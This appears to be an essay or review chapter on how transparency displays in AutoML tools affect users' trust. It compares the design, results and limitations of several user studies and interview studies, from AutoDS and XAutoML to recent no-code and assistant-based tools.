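Dakuo Wang and Justin Weisz, who worked on the 2020 study, also worked on *AutoDS* (Wang, Andres and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with 30 data scientists at a multinational IT company. The participants had up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could for predicting heart disease, using a small dataset of 303 patients and 13 columns of medical information. Half, chosen at random, used a prototype AutoML tool called AutoDS. The other half wrote Python in a notebook, with some starter code and a list of suggested algorithms.

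The researchers measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with heart disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| | AutoDS (15 people) | Notebook (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ROC AUC | .919 | .899 (8 people without errors) |
| People who made an error | 0 | 7 |
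| Confidence in their final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The people who used AutoDS ended up with better models but were less confident in them. But their trust in AutoML in general rose from 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5 over the session, and all 15 said they wanted to use the tool in their daily work. People can evidently come to like a tool while doubting the model it has just built for them, and these results support that distinction much more strongly than one student's comment does.

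The confidence result is a difference between the groups, though, while the trust result is a change within one group. The notebook users rated their trust in AutoML only once, so there is no way to check whether trust would have risen without the tool.

The evidence that AutoDS users produced better models is also weaker than it looks. Eight of the 15 chose the same top-ranked pipeline, so their scores are hardly independent. The researchers took the scores from recordings of the sessions, and the two groups' models may have been tested on different patients. The errors included reporting the wrong measure and forgetting to set aside data for testing. AutoDS handles both automatically, so its users had little chance to make these mistakes. Preventing them is a real benefit of automation. Even some professionals forgot to split the data, which makes the students' low ranking of information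 about the data split look unwise.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the AutoDS users were less confident than the notebook users because people who write their own code become invested in the result. They treat the low confidence as a problem that better explanations should solve. But the notebook users may have been overconfident, since their average rating of 3.3 appears to include the seven who had made errors. The AutoDS users' average of 2.4 seems quite reasonable for a medical model built in half an hour from data on 303 patients, without a doctor's advice.

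The tool was already fairly transparent. It drew the pipelines as it built them, ranked them on a leaderboard, and showed counts of right and wrong predictions, the most important columns and the feature transformations. It could also export the code for any model. These features covered the two cards the students had ranked highest in 2020 and the picture of how a pipeline is created, which they had ranked seventh.

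Users still had questions. One said, "I'm not sure about the features it created for me," and another wanted to know why the tool had selected a random forest in one case and logistic regression in another. Seven people edited the exported code. Two improved their scores, two submitted slightly worse models, and three abandoned their changes. Some changed a setting mainly to see whether the score would change as they expected.

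The code let users see what the tool had decided, but not why. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing the options that the tool rejected and why it rejected them. They also want users to see how the tool creates features, so that users can veto senseless ones, such as the absolute value of gender. But they warn that showing everything would overwhelm people. All 15 users had the same displays, so we can't tell from the study how much the displays helped, and confidence might have been even lower without them.

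### A tool that shows much more

Zöller and colleagues built XAutoML, a tool that puts several of the 2020 suggestions into practice. It takes the results of an AutoML run and lets people compare pipelines, replay the search and inspect the data after each step. It also offers simple surrogate models that approximate complicated ones. It works inside JupyterLab, a programming environment that many data scientists already use.

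The 36 people who had ranked cards for the project came back to test XAutoML in online sessions of about an hour. They first saw a notebook with typical AutoML output: a description of the best pipeline, its error on test data, and a chart of the error during the search. They answered questions about the notebook, then worked through at least 16 tasks in the tool and answered the same questions again.

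Agreement with the statement "I would trust a model constructed by AutoML" rose from 2.77 to 4.00 out of 5. The rise was larger than the 0.9 points in the 2020 experiment, but the design was weaker because everyone saw the sparse notebook first, whereas Drozdal and colleagues had randomised the order. By the second questionnaire, participants had also spent much of an hour learning about AutoML with one of the tool's creators. The rise therefore combines the effects of the displays, practice and attention, and it was measured with a single question.

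What people did with the tool is better evidence of calibrated trust than a rise in ratings. Most of the domain experts quickly rejected the recommended model after looking at its performance and at a surrogate model. Some participants found pipeline steps that did nothing useful by looking at the data between steps, which is good evidence for the suggestion to put data displays inside the pipeline. An AutoML researcher who loaded a system into XAutoML noticed it suddenly favouring very short pipelines, and later found a bug in its code. In these cases the displays gave people reasons to trust something less. The researchers don't report whether the rejected models really were worse, so this doesn't show that people's trust was calibrated.

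The test also gives a reason to be careful with self-rated understanding, which the 2020 experiment relied on. Participants who knew less about machine learning tended to claim a better understanding of what the model did (the correlation between expertise and claimed understanding was -.33). When asked about it, those with little expertise repeated what the model was supposed to achieve, and they remained convinced that it would solve the task even when the interviewer challenged them.

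Participants were lukewarm about personalisation, rating the option to configure the display 3.7 out of 5 on average for helpfulness. Those with only one kind of expertise liked being able to hide irrelevant material, but some others disliked the idea because they wanted to browse everything. Many felt overwhelmed at first, usually for about 40 minutes. Yet participants agreed strongly that the tool gave them enough detail (4.4), and said that too much information was better than too little. Cutting the display down for everyone might therefore make the first session easier but annoy people later.

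One participant had checked a model successfully but said, "I will not trust AutoML in general." The student in the 2020 study had described the opposite case, in which a bad model would not reduce trust in the tool. A single trust score would not separate trust in a model from trust in the tool.

### What happens at work

Other studies test the recommendations by interviewing people who use AutoML in their jobs. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, spoke to 16 people who had applied it to real problems, from fraud detection to drug research. They criticise the 2020 study for using university students and hypothetical tasks. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, also point out that the 2020 study and two other experiments on trust did not recruit current practitioners. They interviewed 29 analysts and managers, although 11 of them knew about AutoML but neither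 used it nor planned to.

The criticism is fair because a student with a packet of screenshots doesn't have to defend a model to a manager, a client or a regulator. Interviews, by contrast, describe real circumstances but can't isolate how a particular display affects trust.

The people Xin and colleagues interviewed rated their tools lowest on transparency, at an average of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for ease of use. Six had returned to manual work for projects where they needed more control. The researchers conclude that displays alone do not create enough trust when the stakes are high, because people must justify how and why they chose a model.

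That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Some of these people complained about tools that showed them very little, and a better display might have kept them using the tools. One engineer said it was hard to trust the tool without information about what was happening behind the scenes. But a product manager who used AutoML to detect fraud described a problem that a chart would not solve. Because the process was automated, the manager had not needed to learn how the models worked, and so found it nearly impossible to explain a decision to a business colleague. The manager had to go back and read the documentation.

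Crisan and Fiore-Gartland conclude from their interviews that trust in the person doing the analysis matters as much as trust in the automated process. Several of their interviewees worried that AutoML would help untrained colleagues make bad decisions faster, and one would have allowed only data scientists to use it. No card in the 2020 deck covered who had built or checked a model, perhaps because each student reviewed models alone.

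Both studies support the advice to fit information to the purpose, and their evidence is more convincing than two students' comments about hyperparameters. Many interviewees used AutoML to build quick prototypes and find out whether an idea was worth pursuing, then did the serious work by hand. One said 80% accuracy was enough for many business uses, while another said models with a financial impact had to pass a very strict review. Someone testing a prototype probably needs little more than a performance score, but a reviewer needs a record of how the team made the model.

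Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviews give less support for adding charts. Interviewees made limited use of visualisation alongside AutoML, and said that good charts took too long to make, slowed down the automation and often brought little benefit. These findings are compatible with the 2020 experiment because the students there got their charts ready-made. The interviews suggest that charts have to appear where people already work, without extra effort, as XAutoML's do for JupyterLab users.

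Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 workplace users about how they cope when a tool doesn't show enough. Two of them called AutoML a "double black box", since it is a hidden process that produces a model whose workings are also hidden. Their workarounds reveal what they needed:

- A software engineer in finance ran the company's existing credit-scoring model beside the AutoML one and became suspicious if the results differed much.
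- Two people examined the search itself. One watched learning curves, which chart performance as training proceeds, and another compared several runs.
- Six people made their own charts, often because the built-in ones were no use for explaining results to clients.

The wish to know how the tool reached its result also appeared in the 2020 study. Comparison with a trusted older model is mostly new, because the students' cards covered comparisons between models but did not mention one already in use. The need to convince an outsider is also mostly new. A technically complete display can make this harder, and one interviewee warned that telling clients too many details would only confuse them more.

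Privacy is another new concern, which 13 of the 19 people raised. Some avoided cloud tools for sensitive data. None of the cards in the 2020 study covered where the data go or who can see them. The students had no reason to notice this gap, because they were looking at somebody else's data on paper.

### Novices, experts and AI assistants

Newer tools are often built for people who have never trained a model. Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, tested one called NovaClass, which builds text classifiers such as fake news detectors. The user chooses which columns to learn from and which to predict, and the software automates nearly all the other choices. A language model answers the user's questions along the way.

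The researchers adapted their questionnaire on trust and understanding from Drozdal and colleagues. All 24 participants built working classifiers, but the 16 who had trained a model before reported more trust and better understanding than the eight who had not.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in the other direction. Ten novices and ten experts used DashAI, a tool for building models without programming. Its explanations, which the 2020 cards lacked, show which columns matter most to a model, how the model's predictions change as one column changes, and how much each column contributed to a single prediction. Novices rated the explanations more favourably and seemed readier to trust the system, while experts more often found them incomplete.

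Neither study is conclusive. In the DashAI study, the difference in ratings of the explanations could be due to chance (p = .08), and answers on the trust scale were not very consistent with each other (alpha of .60). All 20 participants saw the explanations, so the study doesn't show that explanations increased trust, although Abarca and colleagues write as if it did. Thys and colleagues studied only eight novices.

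The two results may also be compatible, because people were judging different things. An expert can trust a simple tool whose hidden steps are easy to guess, yet find its explanations not detailed enough to diagnose a fault. A novice may like an explanation without feeling sure of the tool. If so, sorting users into novices and experts is too crude a basis for personalisation. Starting with a short explanation and letting anyone open the details would be safer.

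Thys and colleagues also asked participants to work out why a model performed badly, which comes close to the test with faulty data that the 2020 experiment lacked. Some categories had far fewer examples than others, and 17 of the 24 participants identified this as the cause. Fifteen used the AI assistant for this, 14 used the data analysis and 13 used a table of right and wrong predictions. Ordinary displays of data and performance, which the students ranked highly in 2020, therefore remained useful beside a conversational assistant. However, finding unbalanced categories is not the same as finding discrimination, and none of these user tests measured how a display of bias affects trust.

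An assistant that answers questions could provide the personalisation that Drozdal and colleagues had in mind, since each user can ask for what they want to know. But the user then has to decide whether to trust the assistant as well. Its answers about a model may be fluent but wrong, and a novice would struggle to notice the errors.

Transparency matters even more with AI agents that write and run a whole analysis. A conventional AutoML tool follows much the same steps each time, so its maker can document them in advance, but an agent may write different code for every dataset, so its user needs a record of each run. The 2020 cards on cleaning, column meanings and performance would still apply. The low-ranked card on splitting the data should probably rank much higher, because users could not assume that the agent had split the data properly. They would also want to know how the agent interpreted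 a vague request and which analyses it tried and dropped. Providing the code would help, but the professionals who used AutoDS had the code and still wanted to know why the tool did what it did.
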